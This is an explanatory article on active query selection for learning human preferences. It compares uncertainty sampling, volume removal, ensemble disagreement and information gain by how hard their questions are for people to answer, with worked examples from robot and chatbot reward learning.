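# Active Query Selection and the Questions People Answer Worst

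## What is active query selection, and what makes a question hard for a person?

In active query selection, a computer program learns what a person wants by asking questions that it chooses itself. The program may steer a robot, rank products or train a chatbot. Its questions, called queries, usually take the form "which of these two options do you prefer?" A program that chooses its queries well should need fewer of them, but people often give poor answers to the queries that look most useful by several common measures.

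*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to pick up plates from a kitchen table and needs to learn how fast its owner would like it to reach for them. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The robot asks whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question would be very informative if the owner could answer it reliably, because it splits the possibilities in half. An owner who prefers a speed below 5 should say 4.9, and one who prefers a higher speed should say 5.1. But the two speeds differ by only about four per cent, so the owner cannot tell the movements apart, and the answer is not much better than a guess.

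### The learning loop

The robot's question is one turn of a loop, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write out in full:

1. The program holds a belief, meaning a probability for every set of values the person might have.
2. It uses that belief to choose a query.
3. The person answers.
4. The program updates the belief in the light of the answer and goes back to step 2.

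The program describes each option by a few features, such as the speed of a movement and its distance from obstacles. The person's "values" are numerical weights on those features, and an option's worth to the person is the weighted sum. The update in step 4 is Bayes' rule. The program multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

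Suppose the robot considers only two kinds of owner, one who cares mostly about speed and one who cares mostly about safety, and gives each a probability of 50%. It shows the owner a quick movement and a careful one to choose between. The first kind of owner would choose the quick movement 88% of the time and the second kind 12% of the time. If the owner chooses the quick one, the probability that they care mostly about speed rises from 50% to 88%. A second answer of the same strength raises it to 98%. But if the two kinds of owner would choose the quick movement 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, one answer would raise the probability only to 52.5%.

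Ideally the program would plan its whole series of queries in advance, allowing for every answer it might get. Planning this way is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method for large cases. Programs therefore tend to look only one query ahead.

Choosing queries carefully is worthwhile because answering them takes people time and effort. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking every phoneme can take 400 times as long. A preference is quicker to give, but the person still has to watch both movements or read both texts, and will do so only a limited number of times. Each volunteer in the 2019 robot study answered 30 queries. Training a language model takes far more comparisons than that, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,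 treat choosing them as a question of how to spend a limited annotation budget. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, put the possible saving from well-chosen comparisons at 80% of the annotation cost, though this figure is best read as what can happen in good conditions.

Settles describes a program that learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labelled messages, it was right 81% of the time if it had chosen the messages itself and 73% of the time if it had drawn them at random. But the labels came from an existing collection of newsgroup posts, so every message was equally easy to get an answer about. Gains measured this way leave out the problem of the kitchen robot.

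### A model of how people answer

Step 4 of the loop needs the chance of each answer, given the person's values. The assumption that supplies it is the answer model, and the usual choice is the logistic choice model, also called Bradley-Terry. If option A is worth V(A) to the person and option B is worth V(B), then

P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B))).

When the two options are worth the same, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the better option is 52.5% with an advantage of 0.1, 88% with an advantage of 2, and 98% with an advantage of 4. The other answers are response errors, meaning they differ from what the person's own values imply. The model therefore predicts errors on 12% of comparisons with an advantage of 2 and on nearly half of those with an advantage of 0.1.

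These advantages have no natural unit and are measured against the person's own inconsistency. Many versions of the model multiply the advantage by a number that represents the person's reliability. With an advantage of 4, halving that number lowers the chance of a right answer from 98% to 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that one number per person can be too crude, because the same annotator may be very reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

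Much of the later argument relies on a stronger assumption in the formula. In the basic version, difficulty depends only on the difference in value between the two options, so two comparisons with the same difference are equally hard by definition, whatever the options look like and however much the person knows about them.

### Entropy and the rules for choosing a query

To compare queries, a program needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes is the sum of −p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

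The same calculation applies to a person's answers. Under the logistic model, and for someone who already knows the person's values, the answer to a comparison with an advantage of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.998 bits, almost that of a fair coin. The entropy falls to 0.53 bits with an advantage of 2 and to 0.13 bits with an advantage of 4.

Entropy also measures the program's uncertainty about the person's values. A program that starts with 1,024 equally likely sets of values has 10 bits of uncertainty. A choice between two options can remove at most 1 bit on average, so even with perfect answers the program needs ten queries to settle on one set. Splitting the possibilities in half is attractive because a perfect answer then removes the full bit.

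Several selection rules follow from these ideas. Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose answer the current model predicts with the least confidence. With two possible answers, that is the question for which each answer's predicted probability is nearest to 50%. Ensemble disagreement uses several trained copies of the model and picks the question on which their predictions differ most. Settles calls it by its older name, query by committee. Volume removal picks the question that should rule out the largest share of the hypotheses about the person's values. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to learn how people want a car to drive. Information gain picks the question that should reduce uncertainty about those values the most, measured in bits.

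A different kind of rule, value of information, selects the question whose answer should most improve the program's eventual decision. If the robot would take the same path around the table under every remaining hypothesis about the owner, another question about paths may teach it something but has no value for that decision. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of a textbook on preference learning, similarly distinguishes reducing uncertainty from acting well despite it. The baseline for all of these rules is random selection, which draws from the available queries by chance.

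### Picking queries from a pool or constructing them

A selection rule also needs candidate queries. In pool-based selection, the program scores each query in a fixed collection and asks the one with the best score. Alternatively, the program can construct a new query, for instance by computing two robot movements that nobody has yet recorded.

A pool of a thousand items contains 499,500 different pairs, and the program may have to score them again after every answer. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) give this computation as one reason to construct queries directly. Another is that the best query may not be in the pool. Sadigh and colleagues constructed pairs of driving trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, and in simulation their program learned faster than programs that did not choose their queries or did not construct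 them. The difference between selecting queries from a pool and constructing them does not always matter so much. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tries a method of each kind on a controller that plans its movements by optimising an objective, and finds that both can beat random sampling.

Constructed queries may mean nothing to the person who has to answer them. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters. The program generated images, and people were supposed to name the character in each. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters with no recognisable symbol, so there was no right answer. The same technique works well when no person has to answer. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast. Even a strange mixture of chemicals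 produced an answer, because the yeast either grew in it or did not. The materials cost a hundredth as much as those for random experiments.

A pool offers some protection because its items typically come from a real source, such as real messages or photographs. How much protection it offers depends on how the researchers filled it. For their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues built a pool of 500,000 queries from robot movements with random actions. Those movements may not resemble anything a person has seen a robot do.

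### What makes a question hard

A question can be hard because the options look alike, as with the two speeds of the kitchen robot. In the 2019 study, volunteers said they could not tell the two movements apart in several of the queries that volume removal produced. The person may have a real preference but cannot see which option satisfies it.

Options can also be clearly different yet almost equal in value, because large merits and large faults cancel. Suppose one path for the robot arm saves a lot of time but passes close to a vase, while another is slow and safe. If the time saved is worth 5 to the owner and the added risk subtracts 4.9, the quick path is better by 0.1. The owner has to weigh one large quantity against another, and a small error in judging either is enough to reverse the answer. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build an economic theory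 of choice on the idea that comparisons are difficult when they involve pronounced tradeoffs.

Both of these are near-ties, and the logistic model gives them the same 52.5%, but one can be much harder for a person than the other. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, if the difference in value stays fixed, options that are more similar are easier to compare. The theory concerns options whose attributes the chooser can read. For example, two phone plans that differ only by a dollar a month are nearly equal in value, but anyone can pick the better one because the prices are printed and cheaper is better. The kitchen robot's owner has no such label to read, so the similarity between the options hides the difference and makes the query harder.

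Near-ties are only part of the problem. In a study of choices under risk, Enke and Shubatt (2023) found that the complexity of a choice accounted for more of the estimated errors than how close the person was to indifference.

The remaining case is the strange one, a query far from anything the person has experience judging. For example, the robot might ask whether to carry the plates stacked on its forearm at head height or slide them across the floor under a cloth. The owner's values may imply a clear answer, since one of these methods may break every plate. But the owner has never seen either method and cannot work out the consequences. A strange case therefore need not be a near-tie. The difference in value may be large, and the logistic model will then predict a confident, correct answer even though the person has no idea which option is better.

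Nadagouda and colleagues argue that comparisons are unreliable when two items are nearly identical, and also when they are so dissimilar that they share no common ground. In their answer model, the person has an ideal point, and the noise in judging an item grows with the square of its distance from that point. Suppose an owner's ideal speed is 5 metres per second and the choice is between 40 and 42. A standard model that compares squared distances, with its noise setting at 1, finds a difference of 144 and treats the answer as certain. The new model, also with its noise setting at 1, gives the slower speed a 52% chance of being chosen.

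For this query the standard model is probably more accurate, since most people would immediately say "the slower one". The new formula makes more sense for options that differ in many respects, where there is no such shortcut. Even there, distance from the ideal is only a proxy for unfamiliarity. People have plenty of practice judging things they dislike, and they may never have had to think about an option quite close to what they want.

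## Why do rules that seek uncertainty pick near-ties?

Uncertainty sampling picks near-ties because it selects the question whose answer is least predictable. An answer is least predictable when the person is equally likely to choose either option, which under the logistic choice model happens when the options are worth the same to them. A program that works from a single best estimate of the person's values will therefore ask about the pair whose estimated values are closest.

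*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows the effect in a small simulation. A program had to learn a reward that varied over a two-dimensional plane, and in each round it chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 points. Uncertainty sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards, so its comparisons ran along the reward's contour lines.

A program that keeps a probability distribution over possibilities, rather than a single estimate, can also predict 50% by averaging across those possibilities. In the earlier example with two kinds of owner, the robot predicts 50% both for the question on which they differ sharply (88% against 12%) and for the one on which they barely differ (52.5% against 47.5%). Uncertainty sampling gives both questions the same score, although the robot would learn far more from an answer to the first.

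### Volume removal and identical options

Volume removal also has this problem, even though it works on the hypotheses themselves. The program gives each hypothesis about the person's values a probability. When the person answers a query, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under that hypothesis. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the volume removed, and the rule selects the query with the largest expected shortfall.

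Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with identical options maximizes this objective. For two options, A and B, the proof is short:

1. Let p be the average probability of answer A over all the hypotheses, weighted by their shares. If the person answers A, the shares shrink to a total of p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If the person answers B, it removes p.
2. The program expects A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The expected removal is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p).
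3. This equals 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)². It can never exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when p = 1/2.
4. If the options are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a 50% chance. Then p = 1/2, and the query reaches the maximum.

With K options, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 1 − 1/K.

The identical query removes half the volume, but it takes exactly half from every hypothesis. Rescaling then doubles every share, which restores the original belief.

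An ideal query gets the same score. Suppose half the hypotheses make answer A certain and the other half make B certain. Then p is again 1/2, but this time the answer eliminates half the hypotheses. (Bıyık and colleagues' proof squares each hypothesis's probability before averaging, while the formula for their program averages first. A query with identical options gets the top score either way, but the ideal query would score zero under the proof's version instead of tying.) Stanford describes a more cautious variant that maximizes the volume removed by whichever answer removes less. That volume is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which also peaks at 1/2.

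Volume removal has nevertheless worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute partly to the optimizer's failure to maximize the objective. The objective has many local peaks, and the search often stops at one of them before it finds a pair of identical movements. The queries at those lesser peaks may be quite informative. Bıyık and colleagues propose maximizing information gain instead, which gives identical options a score of zero.

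### Ensemble disagreement

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for ensemble disagreement in *S-EPOA*. They study a simulated robot that learns from comparisons of short clips of its movement. Suppose the true values of two clips differ by Δ. Each trained copy of the model estimates the two values with some error and uses the logistic formula to turn the estimated difference into a choice probability. They show that the variance of these probabilities across the copies rises as Δ shrinks. The result is approximate because the proof replaces the logistic curve with a similar one that is easier to integrate.

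If the copies' estimates of the difference in value between two clips vary equally for every pair, their predicted probabilities vary most near a tie, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. For example, if the error in each clip's value has a standard deviation of 1, the copies' predictions have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points when the clips are tied, 18 when the true difference is 2, and 6 when it is 4.

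Mu and colleagues also counted how many of the selected pairs were too close for their simulated teacher to tell apart. The teacher answered at random whenever the total rewards of the two movements differed by less than 30% of a recent average. On four walking and running tasks, it could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs that ensemble disagreement selected. Mu and colleagues do not report the figure for randomly chosen pairs, so it is hard to know how much the selection rule contributed. *SENIOR* (2025), another paper on robot learning, similarly says that a clip in which the robot barely moves can score high on uncertainty, yet it teaches the program little and may attract a wrong label.

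The proposition depends on two assumptions about the copies' errors, and neither is very realistic.

Mu and colleagues assume that the errors have the same spread for every clip, but copies trained on many ordinary movements will agree more closely about those than about unusual ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for ordinary clips, the copies' predictions for a perfect tie between two of them have a spread of only 7 percentage points. For a pair with a true difference of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the spread is 18 points, so the rule would select that pair instead. When the spread of the errors varies enough between clips, a rule based on ensemble disagreement selects unusual cases rather than near-ties.

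They also assume that a copy's errors on the two clips are independent. But a network that overrates one clip will probably overrate a similar clip too, and the shared error cancels when the network compares them. For identical clips, every copy predicts exactly 50%, so the disagreement is zero, the lowest possible score. Volume removal gives the same query its highest possible score. The proposition is more convincing for clips that are about equally good but look different to the networks. Even then, the clips may look alike to a person. Mu and colleagues show a pair of very similar movements that ensemble disagreement selected.

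### Fisher information and two kinds of near-tie

Two options can be nearly tied because they are similar or because large differences between them cancel out. These two kinds of near-tie differ in how much we can learn from them, as measured by Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information an observation provides about an unknown quantity.

Start with one feature. Let x be the difference between the options on that feature and w the person's weight on it, so that the person chooses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−wx). Write y = 1 if the answer is A and y = 0 if it is B. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

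y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to w is x(y − p). Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so

Fisher information = p(1 − p) x².

If the slope is near zero, the observed answer would have been about as likely if the weight w were slightly different, so it gives the program little information about w. Information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of w cannot be smaller than 1 divided by the total information.

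The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.25. The factor x² grows with the difference between the options, but uncertainty sampling uses only p(1 − p). The table applies the formula to an owner who weights time saved and safety at 1 each. It treats the weight on safety as known.

| Comparison | Difference in time saved | Difference in safety | Advantage in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Information about the weight on time |
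|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical options | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 |
| Clear difference on one feature | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| Large differences that cancel | 5 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 6.2 |
| One option far better on both | 5 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 99.995% | 0.0013 |

The two near-ties have the same choice probability, but the one whose differences cancel is 2,500 times as informative as the one between nearly identical options. A comparison between nearly identical options is almost as useless as one with an obvious winner.

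With several features, the squared difference becomes a matrix, and one answer gives information about only one combination of weights. In the cancelling comparison, that combination is roughly the rate at which the owner would trade time for safety. The answer gives almost no information about the overall size of the weights, which reflects how consistently the owner chooses.

Textbook treatments often advise asking where p is closest to 0.5, and Stanford's chapter describes this as the principle behind all the active methods it covers. The advice comes from a model of tests in which the questions differ only in difficulty and x is always 1. It also works for ranking chess players, because each player has a separate skill number and x stays large even when two players are evenly matched. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows that the information in a game falls exponentially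 as the gap in skill grows. But when two options approach a tie by becoming more similar, x shrinks along with the difference in value. With a single feature, the best question is therefore fairly easy, even under the logistic model. The formula is greatest at an advantage of about 2.4, where the person chooses correctly 92% of the time.

The D-optimal rule, from the statistics of experimental design, uses the whole formula. It scores a set of queries by the determinant of their combined information matrix, which grows when the answers inform the program about different combinations of weights. Shen and colleagues compared it with seven other rules, using three language models and two datasets of chatbot responses. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts earlier answers led to more accurate learning than the others, including uncertainty sampling. However, other reward models supplied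 the labels, so no person had to weigh the large, cancelling differences that the formula scores highly. Shubatt and Yang identify such pronounced tradeoffs as hard for people.

### The case for seeking near-ties

The rules so far seem to pick near-ties as a side effect of how they measure uncertainty. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a reason to seek them on purpose. Their goal is to correctly predict which option the person prefers in every pair in a pool.

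With that goal, the closest pairs need the most answers. Suppose the program has to identify the better option in a single pair, considered in isolation, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives a lower bound on the number of independent answers needed. Under the ordinary logistic model, the bound is 2 answers for an advantage of 2 and 325 answers for an advantage of 0.1. A program that spreads its questions evenly will settle the easy pairs long before the close ones, and any further questions about the easy pairs are wasted.

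Zhao and Jun turn this into a design objective. The program decides what share of its questions to spend on each pair. For a pair with feature difference z, they take the ratio

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ*|,

where θ* is the person's true weights and H is the Fisher information matrix that results from those shares. The top of the ratio is the program's remaining uncertainty about the difference in value, and the bottom is the true size of that difference. The best design makes the largest ratio in the pool as small as possible. An older criterion, G-optimality, uses only the top of the ratio, so it keeps reducing uncertainty about pairs whose direction is already clear.

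This objective does not favour every near-tie. If the two options become more alike while the proportions of their differences stay the same, the top and bottom of the ratio shrink by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. If value really is a weighted sum of features, a program can learn whether an owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second by asking about 4 and 6 instead. The pairs that require extra answers differ a lot in features but little in value, either because their merits and faults cancel or because they differ in something the person barely cares about.

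Because θ* is unknown, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm works in rounds. It first gets a rough estimate from a warm-up set of questions. In each round, it computes a design for the still-undecided pairs, collects answers to the chosen questions and drops every pair whose estimated difference is clearly above the current tolerance. It then halves the tolerance for the next round. Once no pairs remain, it collects new answers to all the questions from the rounds and fits the final model to them, because the proof requires questions that do not depend on the answers used in the fit.

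Zhao and Jun prove that, at any confidence level the user chooses, the final model predicts every direction correctly. The main term in the number of questions is proportional to the square of the largest ratio under the best design. They also prove a lower bound on the number of questions for any method with the same guarantee. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, the main term is within a factor of about 1.2 of that bound if no advantage in the pool exceeds 2, and within a factor of about 7 if advantages go up to 4.

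They also offer a simpler, greedy rule. The program computes a confidence interval for the difference in value within each pair, then selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose the estimates for three pairs are 3 ± 2, 0.1 ± 0.15 and 0.5 ± 1.5. A rule that selects the widest interval would pick the first pair, although its direction is already settled. Uncertainty sampling would pick the second because its estimate is closest to zero, and the greedy rule would pick the third because its interval would have to shrink the most.

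The greedy rule needs far fewer questions in one example, where one of d unrelated pairs has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. The number of questions grows as d/ε² under a rule based on interval width and as d + 1/ε² under the greedy rule. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs 10,000 questions and the greedy rule needs 200.

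### What the experiments support

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, adding 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five other methods, including random selection. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but almost caught up later. The D-optimal rule did well early and then levelled off.

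In a second test, the trained models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at every budget, but its lead over the D-optimal rule was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These results deserve some weight because people supplied the labels, including whatever mistakes they made on close pairs. But each pair already had one fixed answer, so the experiment could not show how people respond when a program keeps sending them hard questions.

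A third experiment used simulated answers to compare the main algorithm with the same five methods. The pool contained 60 easy pairs, with differences of 0.61 to 1.00, and 40 hard ones, with differences of 0.045 to 0.09. Plain uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It concentrated its questions on the hard pairs, which mostly involved the same combination of features, and learned too little about the rest. Zhao and Jun's algorithm settled the most pairs, both with about 10,000 answers and with about 20,000. The larger number averages about 200 answers per pair, far more than a household robot could ask for.

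The case for near-ties also depends on whether the order of every pair matters. Zhao and Jun object to measures that check only whether a model finds the best response, because the model may still misorder the second and third. This is a fair objection for marking exams, where every candidate's place counts. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated assessors comparing essays in pairs to produce a full ranking. Choosing the pairs with the highest entropy recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule that aims to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty ranked the essays better. The argument is weaker for a robot that only has to pick a good movement. If it gets a near-tie wrong, the owner loses 0.1 units of value. Zhao and Jun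 leave open how much their reward model's accuracy improves the language model that is later trained on it.

Their guarantee also requires people to err exactly as the logistic model predicts, with each answer an independent draw whose probability depends only on the difference in value. Xing works out what happens if it also depends on attention. In that model, the person responds to

η + β × (the true difference in value),

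where β is the attention the person gives to the question and η is a lean towards one option for some other reason, such as its length or position. The ordinary logistic model has β = 1 and η = 0. If β is 0.05, a pair with a large advantage of 2 produces the same 52.5% as a true near-tie. A program that trusts the logistic model will mistake it for one and ask again, although each answer now carries only 1/400 as much information about the difference in value. The number of answers needed to settle a direction grows with 1/β², so halving the attention quadruples it. If β is zero, the answers are coin flips. They have the full 1 bit of entropy, which makes them ideal questions for uncertainty sampling, and they carry no information about the person's values at all.

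A lean towards one option does the most harm at near-ties. Suppose η is 0.2 in favour of the worse option. With an advantage of 2, the person chooses correctly 86% of the time, compared with 88% without the lean. With an advantage of 0.1, the worse option wins 52.5% of the time, so more answers make the program more confident in the wrong direction.

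## Does maximizing information gain avoid the hard questions?

Maximizing information gain avoids many near-ties, provided that the program has a good model of how people answer. Information gain, the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the person's values, equals the difference between two other quantities:

information gain = H(answer) − the average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy in bits, and w is one hypothesis about the person's values. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the person's values, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their probability. Bıyık and colleagues call the first the robot's uncertainty and the second the human's. A question scores well when the program cannot predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

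On the question where the two kinds of owner from earlier differ sharply (88% against 12%), the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the owner's is 0.53 bits, so the information gain is 0.47 bits. On the question where they barely differ (52.5% against 47.5%), the robot's uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the owner's is 0.998 bits, so the gain is 0.002 bits. Uncertainty sampling scores the two questions equally because it uses only the robot's uncertainty.

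The direct calculation gives the same result. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of owner it has. After an answer to the first question, it is 88% sure, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.47 bits. The two calculations always agree because learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the values by the same amount that learning the values would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

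### Which near-ties the second term rules out

When two options are almost identical, they are nearly tied under every hypothesis, so the second term is close to 1 bit. Because the first term can't exceed 1 bit for a question with two answers, the information gain is close to zero.

A question about options whose large differences cancel can still be informative, because the differences cancel only under some weights. The quick path saves 5 units of time but loses 4.9 units of safety. An owner who gives time and safety a weight of 1 each is nearly indifferent. But if the weight on safety is 0.5, the quick path is better by 2.55, and if it is 1.5, the quick path is worse by 2.35. If a program assigns equal probability to these three safety weights, the question's expected information gain is 0.40 bits, even though there is a one-in-three chance that the owner will find it very hard.

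Maximizing information gain therefore avoids questions that would be hard for nearly every possible user in the program's model. It can still select questions that are hard for the person answering, because the program has not yet determined which of those users that person is.

The second term also changes how disagreement between models is scored. Suppose two copies of a model predict 40% and 60% on one question, and 70% and 90% on another. A rule based on the spread of the predictions scores the questions equally. The information gain is 0.029 bits for the first and 0.047 bits for the second, because the predictions for the second are further from 50%.

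### The kitchen robot's question

In the robot speed example, the owner's ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. The value of a speed is the negative of its distance from the ideal, and the owner's answers follow the logistic choice model.

The robot considers pairs of speeds centred on 5. Half of the possible owners prefer the slower speed and half the faster one, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for every pair. The pairs differ only in the owner's uncertainty about the answer. If owners never made mistakes, every pair would yield 1 bit of information.

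When the choice is between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, owners whose ideal is 4.9 or less find the slower speed better by 0.2 and choose it 55% of the time. Owners whose ideal is 5.1 or more prefer the faster speed by the same amount and choose it equally often, while the few in between have a weaker preference. The owner's expected uncertainty is 0.993 bits, so the information gain is 0.007 bits.

When the choice is between speeds of 2.5 and 7.5, half of the possible owners have an ideal below 2.5 or above 7.5. One option is better by 5 for them, and they choose it 99.3% of the time, so their answers have an entropy of 0.06 bits. The other half have ideals between the two speeds, and their answers average 0.46 bits. The overall average is 0.26 bits, and the information gain is 0.74 bits, about 100 times as much as for a choice between 4.9 and 5.1.

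| Speeds offered (m/s) | How often an owner whose ideal is 0 chooses the slower one | Owner's expected uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 55% | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 4.5 or 5.5 | 73% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 or 6 | 88% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 | 99.3% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0 or 10 | 99.995% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The gain levels off because some owners have an ideal close to 5 and are nearly indifferent between the two speeds, however far apart those are. But the gain never quite stops rising, so among pairs centred on 5 the rule picks the pair 0 and 10. Owners must then choose between an arm that does not move and one that moves at 36 kilometres per hour. The model predicts a clear answer from most owners, but the question is odd.

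Questions also get harder as the robot learns. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the ideal speed to between 4.5 and 5.5. The best pair centred on 5 now yields only 0.06 bits, and the owner will answer it correctly 62% of the time on average. No choice of speeds can avoid this, because under every remaining hypothesis the owner is nearly indifferent between the two speeds in any pair centred on 5. A program that maximizes information gain can start with easy questions, but it will eventually have to ask hard ones to find the ideal speed precisely.

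### Where the idea came from

Bayesian statisticians chose measurements by their expected information for decades before anyone applied the idea to robots. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) brought it to machine learning. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used the two-term form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* and called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

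Houlsby and colleagues rewrote the formula mainly to make it easier to compute. To calculate the fall in uncertainty directly, a program has to compute an updated belief for each possible answer to each candidate question. With 1,000 candidates and two answers, that means 2,000 updates, each of which may involve a complicated distribution over many weights. The two-term form needs only the current belief and the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. They also showed that a standard model of pairwise preferences is a special case of classification, so the same method can choose comparisons.

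Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods, including random selection. In one artificial problem, a block of noisy points lay on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which uses only the first term, did badly there because it kept choosing points whose labels were close to random. A form of query by committee that counts only the members' votes, not their confidence, had the same trouble. On real datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels overall, but the advantage was often small. The second term makes a difference only when some answers are noisier than others, and on many of these datasets the entropy rule did just as well, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

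Researchers have since used the same decomposition in different fields. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applies it to choosing which galaxies to label, and describes the aim as "confident disagreement" between possible models. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to pairs of outcomes presented to a decision maker in order to learn that person's utility function.

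Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, give a more geometric description of a good question. They represent foods as points on a map where similar foods lie close together, and a person's taste as another point on the same map. Each comparison of two foods draws a boundary halfway between them, and the answer says which side of it the person is probably on. Their first strategy looks for a boundary with two properties:

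- Given everything the program believes, the person is equally likely to be on either side.
- The program's uncertainty about the person's position is greatest in the direction that crosses the boundary, so the person is likely to be far from it on one side or the other.

Uncertainty sampling over the program's averaged predictions selects only for the first property. The second makes the question easy, since someone far from the boundary has a clear preference. Canal and colleagues prove that, for questions with the first property, the information gain has a lower bound that grows with the person's expected distance from the boundary multiplied by a number for how reliable answers to that pair are. As this product becomes large, the information gain approaches one full bit.

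They also show that even with perfect questions, the lower limit on the average squared error in the estimate of the person's position can halve only once every d/2 questions, because each answer carries at most 1 bit. Here d is the number of dimensions of the map, so the limit can halve every two questions with four dimensions and every ten with twenty.

### The 2019 robot experiments

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain against volume removal, which was then a popular way to choose questions for robots and which gives its highest score to identical options. They used four simulated tasks:

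- an abstract linear system with three controls,
- a car driving near another vehicle,
- a robot that tosses an object into baskets,
- a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a mobile base, reaching for something among obstacles.

For each task, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with randomly drawn feature weights, who answered according to the logistic model. They tracked progress by measuring how closely the weights in the program's belief matched the direction of the user's true weights, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

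Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. It also produced fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early questions, as expected from the speed example. But it produced only slightly fewer than random selection.

Information gain still learned faster when volume removal no longer favored identical options. In a second version of the simulations, users could also answer "about equal", and a user shown two identical movements would give that answer 46% of the time. The extra option helped volume removal, because identical movements no longer received the top score, and it reduced wrong answers under both methods. Information gain also learned faster in three of the tasks when the program constructed its queries instead of selecting them from a pool.

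These simulations favour information gain in one respect. The simulated users made errors exactly as the program's answer model predicted, so the second term of the formula always correctly reflected which questions were hard.

The study with people did not have that advantage. Fifteen volunteers answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, each volunteer first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. They then received 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question. They could not choose "about equal".

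After each question, the volunteers rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two movements apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Information gain also largely avoided the indistinguishable pairs that volume removal had produced. This difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot, but Bıyık and colleagues do not report a significant one for the real robot.

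In a final test with the car and the tossing robot, the volunteers compared two movements, each the best according to the weights one of the methods had learned. They preferred the movement learned through information gain in both cases (p < 0.05). There was no such test on the real robot, because computing its best movement would have taken too long.

This is good evidence that volume removal asks questions that people find hard and that a better rule exists, although the samples are small. Fifteen people who each rate 15 questions per method provide many ratings, but one person's ratings tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of ratings from different people.

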